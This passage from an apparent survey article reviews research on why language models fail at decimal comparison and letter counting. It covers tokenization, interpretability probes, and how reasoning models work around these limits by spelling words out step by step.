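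Transluce used the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11 as one of its case studies. According to Sandoval, Transluce mainly suspected neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. When Transluce turned these neurons down, the error rate fell by 21%, though Sandoval doesn't specify whether this means 21 percentage points or about a fifth of the errors. The model made fewer mistakes on the same tokens, so associations with dates and verses probably contributed to the error.

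The choice of numbers matters as well. Sandoval tried five pairs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version of the model trained to follow instructions. In each pair the smaller number has more digits after the point, and those digits form the larger whole number:

| Pair | Plain question | Question between "Q:" and "A:" |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct |
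| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong |

A model that compared only the last tokens would get all five wrong. Llama got three of them right in both layouts, even though its tokenizer groups digits. Context could explain the difference, because 9.11 is much more strongly associated with a date than 8.12 is, and 10.9 and 10.11 were versions of Apple's Mac operating system. Sandoval instead suspects that the last pair is tokenized differently. That seems unlikely, since Llama 3's tokenizer has a single token for each number of up to three digits and so treats 10 much like 9.

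A wrong answer in *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (2025) fits the context explanation less well, because dates, verses and software versions don't have minus signs. A model compared -9.8 with -9.11, wrote that -9.8 was closer to zero, and concluded that it was greater. That would be true only if 9.11 were larger than 9.8. But the model may have dropped the minus signs first and then compared 9.8 with 9.11 as it usually would.

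### The same question in different layouts

Sandoval's main experiment kept the question fixed and changed the layout. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three forms, 1,000 times each at temperature 0:

- With "Answer:" after the question, the model was always right.
- With "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, the model was always wrong.
- Inside Meta's official chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, it was wrong 95% of the time according to one passage and 100% according to another.

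Both numbers had the same tokens in all three forms, so the tokens alone can't have determined the answer. The 1,000 runs add little evidence, because at temperature 0 they amount to one run repeated. Sandoval's appendix describes the layout with "Q:" and "A:" as the one that reliably works, which contradicts the main text. Which layout fails is therefore uncertain, but the answer depends on the layout in both versions.

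Sandoval then looked for where in the model the processing of the two layouts diverges. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Sandoval recorded the attention in a run with the layout that worked and inserted it into a run with the layout that failed. At layer 10, this corrected the answer in all 1,000 runs, and the reverse swap caused the error. Inserting the working layout's attention at layer 9 or 11 did not help, and replacing a layer's whole output produced gibberish.

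Sandoval reports that any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads in layer 10 corrected the answer every time, but 7 or fewer never did. No combination of odd-numbered heads worked. Replacing part of the attention pattern corrected the answer only when at least 60% of it was replaced. Sandoval concludes that even-numbered heads compare numbers while odd-numbered heads do other work.

This would be a strange way for a network to be organised, because a head's number is only a label and the model's design doesn't treat even and odd heads differently. The reported method also raises doubts. Sandoval claims to have tested every combination of the 16 even heads 50 times. With 65,535 combinations, that would take more than 3 million runs, but the paper reports "more than 3,000". According to one chart's caption, each even head also succeeds completely on its own, but according to the text, at least eight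 are needed.

Another measurement, at layer 25, doesn't show whether the model was going to answer 9.8 or 9.11. In the working layout, "9" became the most probable next token at that layer, but both numbers begin with that token. Sandoval takes this as the point where the model commits to 9.8.

The correction at layer 10 may also not generalize to other pairs of numbers. It worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but failed for 10.9 and 10.11, the only other pair on which the model made the error. Sandoval reports an 80% success rate, but this includes the three pairs that needed no correction.

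### Which explanations can hold together

The layout result rules out the explanation that models always compare the last tokens, but the tokenizer could still play a smaller role. A single token for 11 might make a model more likely to compare 11 and 9 as whole numbers, while the surrounding text determines whether it does. Sandoval reports higher error rates for instruction-trained models with grouped digits, which fits this possibility, as far as those rates can be trusted.

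Context and layout could also be parts of the same cause. A certain layout may resemble text that contains verse or version numbers, and so strengthen that reading of 9.11. Sandoval examined ten neurons that were active on the tokens of 9.11, and nine were slightly more active in the chat layout than in the plain one. Pushing eight such neurons towards their values in the layout that gave correct answers did not correct the answer. But Sandoval had not selected them for any link to dates or verses, so this result doesn't contradict Transluce's.

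Qwen2.5 made the error with separate digits, so grouped digits aren't necessary for it. It is still unknown whether grouping makes the error more frequent. A fair test would give the same model both kinds of token, but a trained model is adapted to its own tokenizer. Yang and colleagues tried changing the tokenizer, among other things, while fine-tuning trained models. None of the changed versions matched the original model, while ordinary fine-tuning improved many number tasks. They suspect that such changes disrupt what the model has already learned, so their result doesn't show that the original tokens were harmless.

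### Decimal comparison in models of 2025 and 2026

A reasoning model can avoid the error by writing both numbers with the same number of decimals. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 8.11 and 8.9. The model rewrote 0.9 as 0.90, compared it with 0.11, and answered correctly. Even a whole-number comparison then gives the right result, since 90 is larger than 11. A chain of thought helps only if the model uses a sound method in it. The Qwen2.5 answer about 9.11 and 9.8 also included written reasoning, but it left out this step.

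There are fewer measurements of this error than examples of it. Yuchi and colleagues report in a footnote that models were 100% accurate when both numbers were in the same notation. Their study included GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering, which scored 94.2% on mixed notation. But the ordinary numbers in their printed examples are whole numbers such as 560 and 1234, so the footnote may not cover decimals of different lengths, such as 9.11 and 9.9.

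Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on the *Number Cookbook* benchmark, which includes choosing the larger or smaller of two decimals. Gemini 3 ran once with minimal thinking and once with high thinking, which makes it the best available comparison of reasoning with direct answers. These are its results across all tasks:

| Gemini 3 setting | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers | Tokens per question |
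|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal thinking | 92.5% | 63.4% | 293 |
| High thinking | 86.4% | 85.0% | 6,247 |

Extended thinking improved scores on longer numbers and slightly lowered them on shorter ones. On the longer numbers, scores rose by about 29 percentage points for arithmetic and digit operations, and by about 9 for the group of tasks that includes comparison, rounding and converting between notations. Ni doesn't give separate decimal-comparison scores with and without extended thinking.

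For decimal comparison, Ni reports only how long the numbers could become before accuracy fell below 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed above that threshold with much longer numbers than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 did, and Ni attributes this to differences between tokenizers. Bie and colleagues inferred that Gemini 2.5 receives single digits and that Claude Opus 4.1 receives groups of three. If the newer versions split numbers the same way, a model with grouped digits did better than one with single digits, which would weaken Ni's explanation.

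The limit may not reflect how well models compare numbers, because the benchmark requires them to write out the larger number in full, and a model could choose the right number but copy it incorrectly. Yang and colleagues found that with the longest decimals, models often gave answers whose length was off by about 30 to 60 digits. Ni's survey also calls for some caution, because it credits *Number Cookbook* to the wrong authors and its reference list still contains a reminder to check an entry before submission.

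No one appears to have published an error rate for 2025 or 2026 reasoning models on short pairs such as 9.11 and 9.9. The common belief that these models no longer make the error may well be right, but it is based on individual answers.

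## What larger models learn about the letters inside their tokens

Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer, so a larger model receives "strawberry" as the same tokens as a smaller one. If the larger model counts the r's more accurately in a direct answer, it has either learned more about how its tokens are spelled or uses that knowledge better.

### How training text reveals spelling

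Some text gives spellings outright, as when someone spells a name letter by letter, but this is rare because readers can already see the letters. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) compares spellings with common-sense facts, which writers also leave out because everyone knows them.

Most of the clues are indirect. A typo changes how the tokenizer splits a word, and so can a capital letter or a punctuation mark. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, list 16 variants of "strawberry" as GPT-4's tokenizer splits them, including these three:

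| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| "strawberry" after a space | stra, wberry |
| "strawberry" after an opening bracket | (str, aw, berry |
| "STRAWBERRY" after an apostrophe | 'S, TR, AW, B, ERRY |

The variants occur in similar sentences, so a model can learn that they stand for the same word. The capitalized version has a separate token for B. Once the model has linked the variants, that token is a clue that "wberry" contains a b.

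The 16 variants use 22 different tokens, and GPT-4's vocabulary has 11 entries for versions of "apple". The model has to learn the spelling of each entry separately. Rabe and colleagues accept that a model can do this with enough data, but they argue that it learns inefficiently.

In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026) deliberately strengthened the indirect clues by splitting the same text into tokens in randomly varying ways during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. They report in a workshop version of the paper that models trained this way learned spelling-level detail in addition to what they learn from standard tokens.

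### Letters in token embeddings

Researchers find out what a model has learned about letters by fitting a probe to predict, from the model's internal numbers for a token, whether the token contains an r, for example. They test the probe on tokens they didn't use to fit it, so it can't succeed by memorizing the answers.

The first results of this kind came in 2022, when Itzhak and Levy partly reconstructed the spelling of words from embedding tables. In *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?* (2022), Kaushal and Mahowald trained a probe for each letter of the alphabet to predict whether a token contains it, and the probes generally did better on larger models. According to Uzan and Pinter's summary, Kaushal and Mahowald attributed the models' knowledge of letters to the different ways tokenizers split related words.

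In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) found that the early figures were too optimistic. The highest accuracies that Kaushal and Mahowald reported applied only to the letter z. Token length could also raise the early probes' scores, because a long token is more likely to contain any given letter. Sato and Sasano repeated the test, on which guessing would score 50%, over the whole alphabet, with and without matching the lengths of the tokens that contained the letter and those that didn't.

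| Model | Lengths not matched | Lengths matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-2 | 79.4% | 75.5% |
| BERT-base | 69.1% | 67.1% |

GPT-J is by far the largest of the three, so the order fits the idea that larger models learn more about spelling. But the models were also trained on different text, which could explain part of the gap. Even for GPT-J, the probe was wrong about one time in six on a question easier than counting a letter or giving its position.

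Sato and Sasano also trained a small GPT-style model. Probe accuracy on this model fell from 80.4% for tokens of up to three characters to 62.3% for tokens of seven or more. This fits the finding that GPT-4o locates letters less accurately inside longer tokens.

They then looked for the source of the information by changing the training text. In one version, they gave every vocabulary entry a fixed random spelling, which kept the grammar but broke any link between a word's letters and its meaning. In another, they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred, so that no word kept a consistent spelling. For comparison, they also trained models with whole words as tokens.

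| Training text | Subword tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random spellings | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Random letters each time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points when spelling was unrelated to meaning. In ordinary English, words with related meanings or the same grammatical ending often share letters, so a model can infer some letters from how a token is used.

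The 58.2% for random letters is more surprising, since that text contained no spelling patterns. Sato and Sasano traced it to the order in which the tokenizer applies its merges. For example, if the tokenizer merges b with c before c with d, it may split abcd into "a" and "bcd". With the opposite order, it may produce "ab" and "cd". Tokens that end in certain letters are therefore rarely followed by tokens that begin with certain others, and a model can learn these patterns.

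A test of this explanation used a tokenizer designed with known merges and a model trained, again, on random letters. The probe scored 62.4%. It scored 50.1% when each token was replaced with a random one of the same length, which destroyed the patterns between neighbouring tokens. Although the tokenizer hides the letters inside each token, the order of the tokens carries some information about them.

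*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that large models could spell out single tokens on request, but a linear probe could not extract the letters from the token embeddings. Extracting them required a more flexible, non-linear probe. The embedding may contain the spelling in a form that is hard to read, or the model may supply some of it in later layers.

### Correct counts that do not reach the answer

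A model can have information about a word's letters and still miscount them. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for the point where this happens. They tested 12 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, half of them trained to follow instructions. The models answered 10,000 questions such as how many i's are in "distribution". The answer was one, two or three, with equal numbers of words for each. Each model had to give the number as its next token.

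Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, though most of the instruction-trained models scored about 40%. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

Datta and colleagues fitted linear probes to every layer to test whether the correct count was present. For single tokens, the probes scored above 90% in the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B. At the last token of the word, where the model has to combine the counts from several tokens, they scored above 80% in most layers of all the models. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the score for Qwen2.5-3B dropped below 80%. The probes could recover the count even when the model answered incorrectly. Ait Hou and colleagues found a similar gap when models counted the items in lists.

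Datta and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to see what happened between the middle layers and the answer. It uses the network's state at a given layer to calculate which answer the model would give if it stopped there. They applied it to about 100 questions that each model got wrong. The final layer raised the probability of the usual wrong answer, "1", by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and about 7 points in Llama-3.2-3B. They conclude that a few components in the last layers suppress a correct count that the model has already computed.

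The probe results are good evidence that these small models contain information about letter counts, but the gap between the probes' accuracy and the models' own is smaller than it looks. Zero was one of the counts a probe could choose, and rare letters had too few words with two or three copies to include those counts. A probe for a rare letter may therefore have had only two options, so that guessing would score 50%. Word length may also have helped the probes, because a word with three e's is usually longer than a word with one. Sato and Sasano matched word lengths, but Datta and colleagues don't report doing so.

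The evidence for suppression is weaker. Because Datta and colleagues chose questions that the model got wrong, the wrong answer had to be the most probable one by the last layer. If the earlier layers did not yet favor any number, the wrong answer would also gain probability near the end, even if no component suppressed the right one. A second experiment gives their account some support. They copied the activity of single attention heads from a run on the original question into a run on an altered one, and one late head in Qwen2.5-3B made the right answer less likely. A stronger test would be to switch off the suspected components and see whether the model counts better.

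Datta and colleagues also claim that scale doesn't solve the problem. Their models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern as those with 2 to 3 billion, and they expect it to continue in much larger models, though they acknowledge that they tested none above 9 billion. In CharBench, Uzan and Pinter's test of letter questions, GPT-4o counted letters correctly 89.5% of the time when answering directly, which is hard to reconcile with that expectation. The scores from the two studies are not directly comparable, because CharBench didn't balance its words between one, two and three copies of the counted letter, but a model that guessed like the small Llama models would have done far worse.

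### When letter skills appear during training

Cosma and colleagues trained about 60 small models from scratch so they could track how long learning took, which testing a finished model can't show. They invented vocabularies of 256 to 32,768 "words", each a random string of four, six or eight letters with its own token. The 19 training tasks used sentences made from these words. Seven tasks involved whole words, such as reversing their order, and 12 involved letters, such as deleting every r, but none involved counting.

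The tasks gave the models an indirect way to learn spellings. A word with a deleted letter is no longer in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into single letters. The model receives the whole word as one token and has to produce the remaining letters as separate tokens. After many such examples, it can learn which letters each token contains.

For a long time the models made almost no progress on the letter tasks, and then they improved suddenly. Cosma and colleagues recorded the training step at which accuracy first exceeded 0.5%. These are the results for four-letter words:

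| Vocabulary | 10 million parameters | 45 million | 150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 words | Not within 750,000 steps | 180,000 | 81,000 |
| 16,384 words | Not within 750,000 steps | 260,000 | 110,000 |

Larger models learned the letters inside their tokens sooner, and a larger vocabulary delayed this learning. Doubling the vocabulary multiplied the number of steps needed by 1.44 for the 45-million-parameter model and by 1.36 for the largest one. Cosma and colleagues expect a factor of about 1.41, the square root of 2, because in their theory the delay is proportional to the square root of the number of words times the letters per word. They base this on percolation theory, which describes how separate links suddenly join into one large network. On this account, a model learns individual links between tokens and letters with little visible benefit until enough of them connect for the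 skill to work on most words.

They also added a small module that gave the model the letters of each token. With the module, the 10-million-parameter model needed 77,000 steps for the smaller vocabulary, slightly fewer than the 150-million-parameter model needed without it. Most of the difficulty therefore came from having to discover the spellings, a direct effect of the tokenizer.

Cosma and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in practice because developers keep enlarging their models' vocabularies, and larger vocabularies tend to contain longer tokens. Gemma 3's vocabulary, for example, has 256,000 tokens. When the researchers used Wikipedia sentences with the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, the ordinary model never learned the letter tasks during training, while the model with the letter module improved.

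It is uncertain how far these results apply to commercial models, which are many times larger. The invented words also had no prefixes, endings or related words, so the models lacked the clues from meaning and grammar that Sato and Sasano found in ordinary text. But these models were trained constantly on letter tasks, while most of a commercial model's training text never mentions letters.

Rabe and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ordinary web text. They trained two models of about 0.9 billion parameters on the same text in the same order, with GPT-4's tokenizer. One had standard embeddings. For the other, they added information about the first 16 bytes of each token to its embedding. The two models then answered short questions about English words:

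| Task | Standard embeddings | Embeddings with spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write the word backwards | 0% | 0% |

Rabe and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that hidden letters cause counting errors than Xu and Ma's test, which separated letters with dashes. Neither of Rabe and colleagues' models faced an unfamiliar kind of input, because each had used its own embeddings throughout training. The model with the spellings counted more than twice as well, so some of the other model's errors came from lacking the spellings. But at this size, the model with the spellings still gave a wrong count almost three times out of four, and neither model could reverse a word.

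### Direct answers from smaller and larger models

CharBench compares direct answers from much larger models. Uzan and Pinter tested two pairs of related models and Mistral-7B, a small model from another developer. The last column shows how strongly a model's accuracy in counting letters correlated with the true count.

| Model | Count a letter | Find first occurrence | Find last occurrence | Correlation with true count |
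|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 71.7% | 20.8% | 15.9% | -0.531 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.9% | 34.1% | 20.7% | -0.011 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.2% | 54.2% | 41.0% | -0.478 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 42.9% | 27.1% | -0.359 |
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 64.7% | 63.1% | -0.340 |

Within each pair, the larger model did better on all three tasks. (OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models, but it sells GPT-4o-mini as the small version.) Larni and colleagues found the same trend when Qwen3.5 models counted all the characters in a string. The models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8%, respectively.

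Model size is a poor predictor of letter-counting accuracy across families. On CharBench, Mistral-7B beat Llama-3.3-70B by almost 10 percentage points with a tenth of the parameters. Mistral was much more accurate when the letter occurred only once, while Llama's accuracy hardly depended on the count. These correlations suggest that Mistral tended to answer "one", which can score well without counting, as in Xu and Ma's test. The same tendency gave Qwen and Gemma scores of only about 33% in Datta and colleagues' balanced test, so Llama might well have beaten Mistral on a balanced version of CharBench.

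Habitually answering "one" helps less with finding a letter's position than with counting letters, and the Mistral and Llama models rank in order of size on both position tasks. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini by 36 points at finding the last occurrence of a letter but by only 7 points at counting, partly because the smaller model already counted well. The larger models seem to have learned more about the order of letters inside their tokens, although better counting of positions could also explain these results.

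Datta and colleagues found no real improvement in letter counting as models grew from 2 to 9 billion parameters, and even their larger models each mostly repeated a single answer. The gains in CharBench come from models with at least 70 billion parameters and from OpenAI's models of unknown size. No study used the same letter-counting questions to test one model family from a few billion to several hundred billion parameters.

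### Word replacements that change only the tokens

A model also needs spelling knowledge to recognize that two different tokens produce the same visible word. *Say Anything but This* tested this ability in 11 open-weight models with 270 million to 30 billion parameters. The researchers bracketed 5% of the words other than common function words in news articles and told the models to replace only the bracketed words. They collected more than 11,000 attempts.

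Sometimes a model returned the same word in different tokens, which the researchers call a phantom edit. For example, it could receive "unbelievable" as one token and write it as "un", "bel" and "ievable". In Gemma3-4B, about 72% of phantom edits replaced one token with another, mostly by switching between the versions of a word with and without a leading space. About 20% used more tokens than the original word, and only 2% used fewer.

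Phantom edits occurred in models of all sizes. In the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, some larger models replaced no more words than smaller ones, and some replaced fewer. The researchers conclude that adding parameters can't solve the problem, because phantom edits come from a vocabulary that allows several token sequences for the same text. They think the model treats a new token sequence as a successful replacement even when it spells the same text.

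Many of these cases have a simpler explanation. A word directly after an opening bracket has no space before it, so the tokenizer uses the token without a leading space. If the model copies the word into its answer but leaves out the bracket, it will normally use the token with a leading space, so the token changes even though the model has only copied the word. Such a case would show that the model ignored the instruction, but not whether it recognized the two tokens as the same word.

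The researchers also blocked the tokens that had produced phantom edits and reran the test. Phantom edits fell to between 0% and 5%, and most models left fewer words unchanged. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could already do the task and that the tokenizer had caused their errors. But the block also prevented a model from copying the word in those tokens, so it would have had to write something else whether or not the tokenizer was the cause. The experiment shows that larger models are not always better at a simple editing task, but it is weak evidence that the tokenizer is the reason.

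### Parameters, training data and practice

When a larger model answers letter questions better, its size may not be the cause. Developers often train their larger and newer models on more text, which may include more exercises with letters. Comparisons of commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini can't separate the effect of size from that of training data, because outsiders don't know what text either model was trained on.

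Cosma and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of parameter count. They widened the network while keeping the tasks and vocabulary the same, and the wider models learned the letter tasks in fewer steps. However, their largest model had only 150 million parameters, and the result concerns the speed of learning, so a smaller model might reach the same level with longer training.

More text should help as well, because it contains more typos, variants and spelled-out words. But when Rabe and colleagues trained models of about 100 million parameters on ten times the usual amount of text, the estimated computing power saved by adding each token's spelling to its embedding rose from 9.8% to 12.5%. If the extra text had taught the ordinary model its spellings, the saving should have fallen. However, they measured how well the models predicted text in general, and most of that benefit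 may have little to do with spelling. In another experiment, the model kept about three quarters of the improvement when they gave each token the spelling of a different, randomly chosen token.

The effect of practice is the easiest to demonstrate, because researchers can train a finished model further without changing its size or tokenizer. Xu and Ma doubled Llama 3's accuracy at letter counting this way. *StringLLM* (2024) reports average gains of 39 to 57 percentage points on text-manipulation tasks for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models' scores on general benchmarks changed by less than 1.5 points on average. They answered by writing code, so they may have learned to write the right program rather than how their tokens are spelled.

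Some correct answers may reflect training on one famous question, how many r's are in "strawberry". Rabe and colleagues found in November 2025 that leading models answered it correctly but failed on small variations. Google's Gemini gave a wrong answer when the question included an extra r in "strawberry" and a remark in parentheses, and ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 also made errors on altered questions. In January 2026 the researchers collected screenshots that they consider evidence of explicit training on the original question.

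Screenshots of selected failures can't show how often a model fails or what its developer trained it on. A model could also have learned the answer without special effort by its developer, because people have discussed the question online since 2024 and later training text probably includes those discussions. CharBench largely avoids this problem because most of its strings aren't popular test questions, but the seven models Uzan and Pinter tested all date from 2024 or earlier.

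## How reasoning models get around the tokenizer

A model that can't directly report how many r's a token contains can still answer correctly if it spells out the word and counts the r's in what it has written. Reasoning models often do this without being asked.

### The strawberry question, step by step

GPT-4o receives "strawberry" after a space as the single token 101830, so a direct answer depends on what it remembers of that token's spelling. In a chain of thought, a model can instead write one letter at a time and keep a running count:

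| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | s | t | r | a | w | b | e | r | r | y |
| Count of r's | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each letter is now its own token. At position 8, the model only has to check whether the latest letter is an r and, if so, add one to the previous count. It reads the letter and the count from its own text, so it no longer has to recall a fact about token 101830.

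*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) gives another reason why writing down the count helps. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces the next token. When it writes the count down, the count becomes part of the input for the next token, so the model can continue for as many steps as the word has letters.

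One step still depends on remembered spelling. The input doesn't show that token 101830 starts with an s, so the model has to recall the word's ten letters before it can write them out. If it leaves out an r, it will get two r's even if it counts correctly.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of this error. GPT-4o mini had to count the a's in a string of a's and b's, and it listed the letters one by one with a running count. It correctly counted the a's it had listed, but it had left out one of the three in the last group, so it answered five instead of six.

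### Visible letters and written steps

Spelling a word out makes its letters visible and lets the model count in steps. Zhang and colleagues tested these two effects separately. They generated random strings of a's and b's, 1,000 for each range of lengths, and wrote each string in four formats. In one, the letters run together, and the tokenizer usually joins two to four of them into one token. Two others separate the letters with spaces or commas, but each letter often shares its token with a separator. The last uses both quotation marks and commas, which give each letter its own token.

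GPT-4o mini counted the a's either directly or in a chain of thought, for which the prompt told it to keep a counter:

| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, chain of thought | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run together | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
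| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

On the shorter strings, giving each letter its own token raised accuracy from 30.1% to 50.7%, and using a chain of thought instead raised it to 45.7%. Using both raised it to 96.8%. On the longer strings, separate letter tokens made almost no difference to answers given without a chain of thought. This may explain why Xu and Ma found no general benefit when they separated the letters of words.

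On the longer run-together strings, the chain of thought lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that all the errors they analysed there were undercounts, as one would expect if the model lost letters while copying the string and then counted only those that remained.

Telling the model to keep a running count, rather than only to think step by step, also raised accuracy from 34.9% to 56.1% for 30 to 40 letters in quotation marks.

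Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the other model in the study, did much better when the letters were hidden inside tokens. Using a chain of thought, it counted the a's correctly in 86.3% of the shorter run-together strings and 50.6% of the longer ones. When commas and spaces separated the letters, it scored 94.9% and 91.4%. It did slightly worse with quotation marks, perhaps because the extra tokens made its chains of thought too long.

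Neither model was a reasoning model, and the strings were harder to spell out than ordinary words. A model's training text probably includes "strawberry" spelled out, but not a particular random sequence of 35 a's and b's. The results therefore show how the method performs when the spelling step is weak, and probably understate how well it works on familiar words.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on SubTokenTest

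*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of ordinary and reasoning models. It tests nine models on 1,700 items across ten tasks, based on practical work that depends on single characters, such as masking card numbers or reading a map made of text.

The cleanest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made R1 by training the base version of V3 further, mostly with reinforcement learning, so the two models share a tokenizer and a size. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except in the last row. Where a task has two parts, both rows give the average number of tokens for the whole task.

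| Task | V3 | R1 | Tokens, V3 | Tokens, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a word as someone types it | 86% | 95% | 21 | 2,102 |
| Replay a typing log with backspaces | 0% | 94% | 21 | 2,102 |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 30% | 43% | 814 | 14,971 |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 77% | 85% | 485 | 3,150 |
| Restore text with look-alike characters | 70% | 77% | 1,366 | 10,151 |
| Mask phone, card and ID numbers | 54% | 96% | 241 | 3,216 |
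| Write aligned tables | 41% | 23.9% | 425 | 15,281 |
| Read a tree diagram | 78% | 95% | 446 | 4,038 |
| Find a path in a tree diagram | 93% | 99% | 446 | 4,038 |
| Read a Sokoban map | 79% | 99% | 331 | 1,478 |
| Read a FrozenLake map | 93% | 99% | 289 | 1,010 |
| Judge a Gomoku board, rows and columns | 53% | 93% | 2,213 | 13,801 |
| Judge a Gomoku board, diagonals | 30% | 81% | 2,213 | 13,801 |
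| Find differences between character grids | 0.07 | 0.97 | 1,331 | 12,665 |

The last row gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses real differences or reports false ones. To compare the grids, a model has to give the row and column of every character that differs, but a single token may cover several neighbouring characters. R1 found nearly all the differences but used about ten times as many tokens as V3, and 100 times as many on the keystroke tasks.

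In the board game Gomoku, a player wins with five stones in a row. Each board was a block of W's, B's and E's, for white, black and empty. To check a diagonal, a model needs the exact column of each stone in five successive rows, and the tokenizer may divide each row differently. In its chains of thought, R1 split rows into single letters, as in the strawberry example. In one case it used more than 12,000 tokens, many of them to split a simple row again and again.

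GPT-4 and GPT-5 showed a similar contrast. GPT-4 scored 0% on the typing logs and had an F1 score of 0.04 on the grids, while GPT-5 scored 100% and 0.98. But OpenAI released the models more than two years apart, and they differ in much more than reasoning, including their tokenizers.

Hou and colleagues kept the logic of the tasks simple so that errors would come from trouble with characters. They attribute R1's gains to its tendency to split tokens into letters. But the benchmark has no version in which the models receive every character separately, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from making characters visible.

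The results on the typing logs suggest that much of it comes from the written steps. If someone types "hellp", presses backspace and types "o", the correct result is "hello". A long log requires many such updates in order, and V3 answered with hardly any intermediate text. It scored 0%, probably more because it skipped the steps than because it couldn't spell the words. It got 86% on the task of showing a word as someone types it (p, pe, per and so on), where the answer itself is a sequence of small steps.

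### Less reasoning and more reasoning

OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, has a setting for how much effort it spends on its chain of thought. Hou and colleagues ran it on low and on high:

| Task | Low effort | High effort | Tokens, low | Tokens, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku, diagonals | 42% | 97% | 2,310 | 15,259 |
| Gomoku, rows and columns | 77% | 97% | 1,827 | 10,816 |
| Differences between grids (F1) | 0.58 | 0.95 | 2,744 | 7,237 |
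| Ciphers | 14% | 38% | 3,404 | 24,118 |
| Look-alike characters | 20% | 47% | 619 | 3,325 |
| Number masking | 86% | 88% | 895 | 3,563 |
| Keystrokes, both tasks | 95% | 97% | 676 | 1,997 |

With low effort, o4-mini scored not far above 33% on Gomoku diagonals, which is about what guessing would score if the three outcomes (white wins, black wins or neither) were equally common. On the grids, its F1 at low effort fell from 0.78 with three differences to 0.45 with nine, while at high effort it stayed above 0.93. Lowering the effort hardly reduced its scores on the keystroke and masking tasks, presumably because their strings are short enough to work through with little reasoning.

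A chain of thought is not enough by itself. DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train smaller models, a method called distillation. Hou and colleagues found that the distilled model with 7 billion parameters did worse on most tasks than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. On the Sokoban maps, the distilled model scored 11% using 2,839 tokens per answer, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 29% using 41. At 32 billion parameters, the distilled model did far better than the ordinary one on maps (69% against 37% for Sokoban) but worse on diagonal Gomoku lines (27% against 35%).

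Hou and colleagues think the small model can't keep track of individual characters, so a longer chain of reasoning adds noise. This comparison is less controlled than the one between V3 and R1, because DeepSeek built its 7-billion-parameter model from a mathematics version of Qwen 2.5, which may have been weaker at following instructions from the start.

They also used this model to test whether more reasoning keeps helping. For biological sequences of 20 units, they fixed the length of the chain of thought. If the model tried to finish early, they inserted "Wait" to make it continue, and if it ran over, they cut it off. Its answers became more similar to the correct ones as the chain of thought grew to about 2,048 tokens, then got clearly worse at longer lengths.

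That limit applies to one weak model on one task. The method also forces a model to continue after it has reached an answer, so it may change a correct answer to a wrong one. R1 used more than 12,000 tokens on the grids and found nearly every difference, so 2,000 tokens isn't a general limit. But reasoning can also make stronger models less accurate. Larni and colleagues found that thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6% when it was given four worked examples.

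### Ciphers and aligned tables

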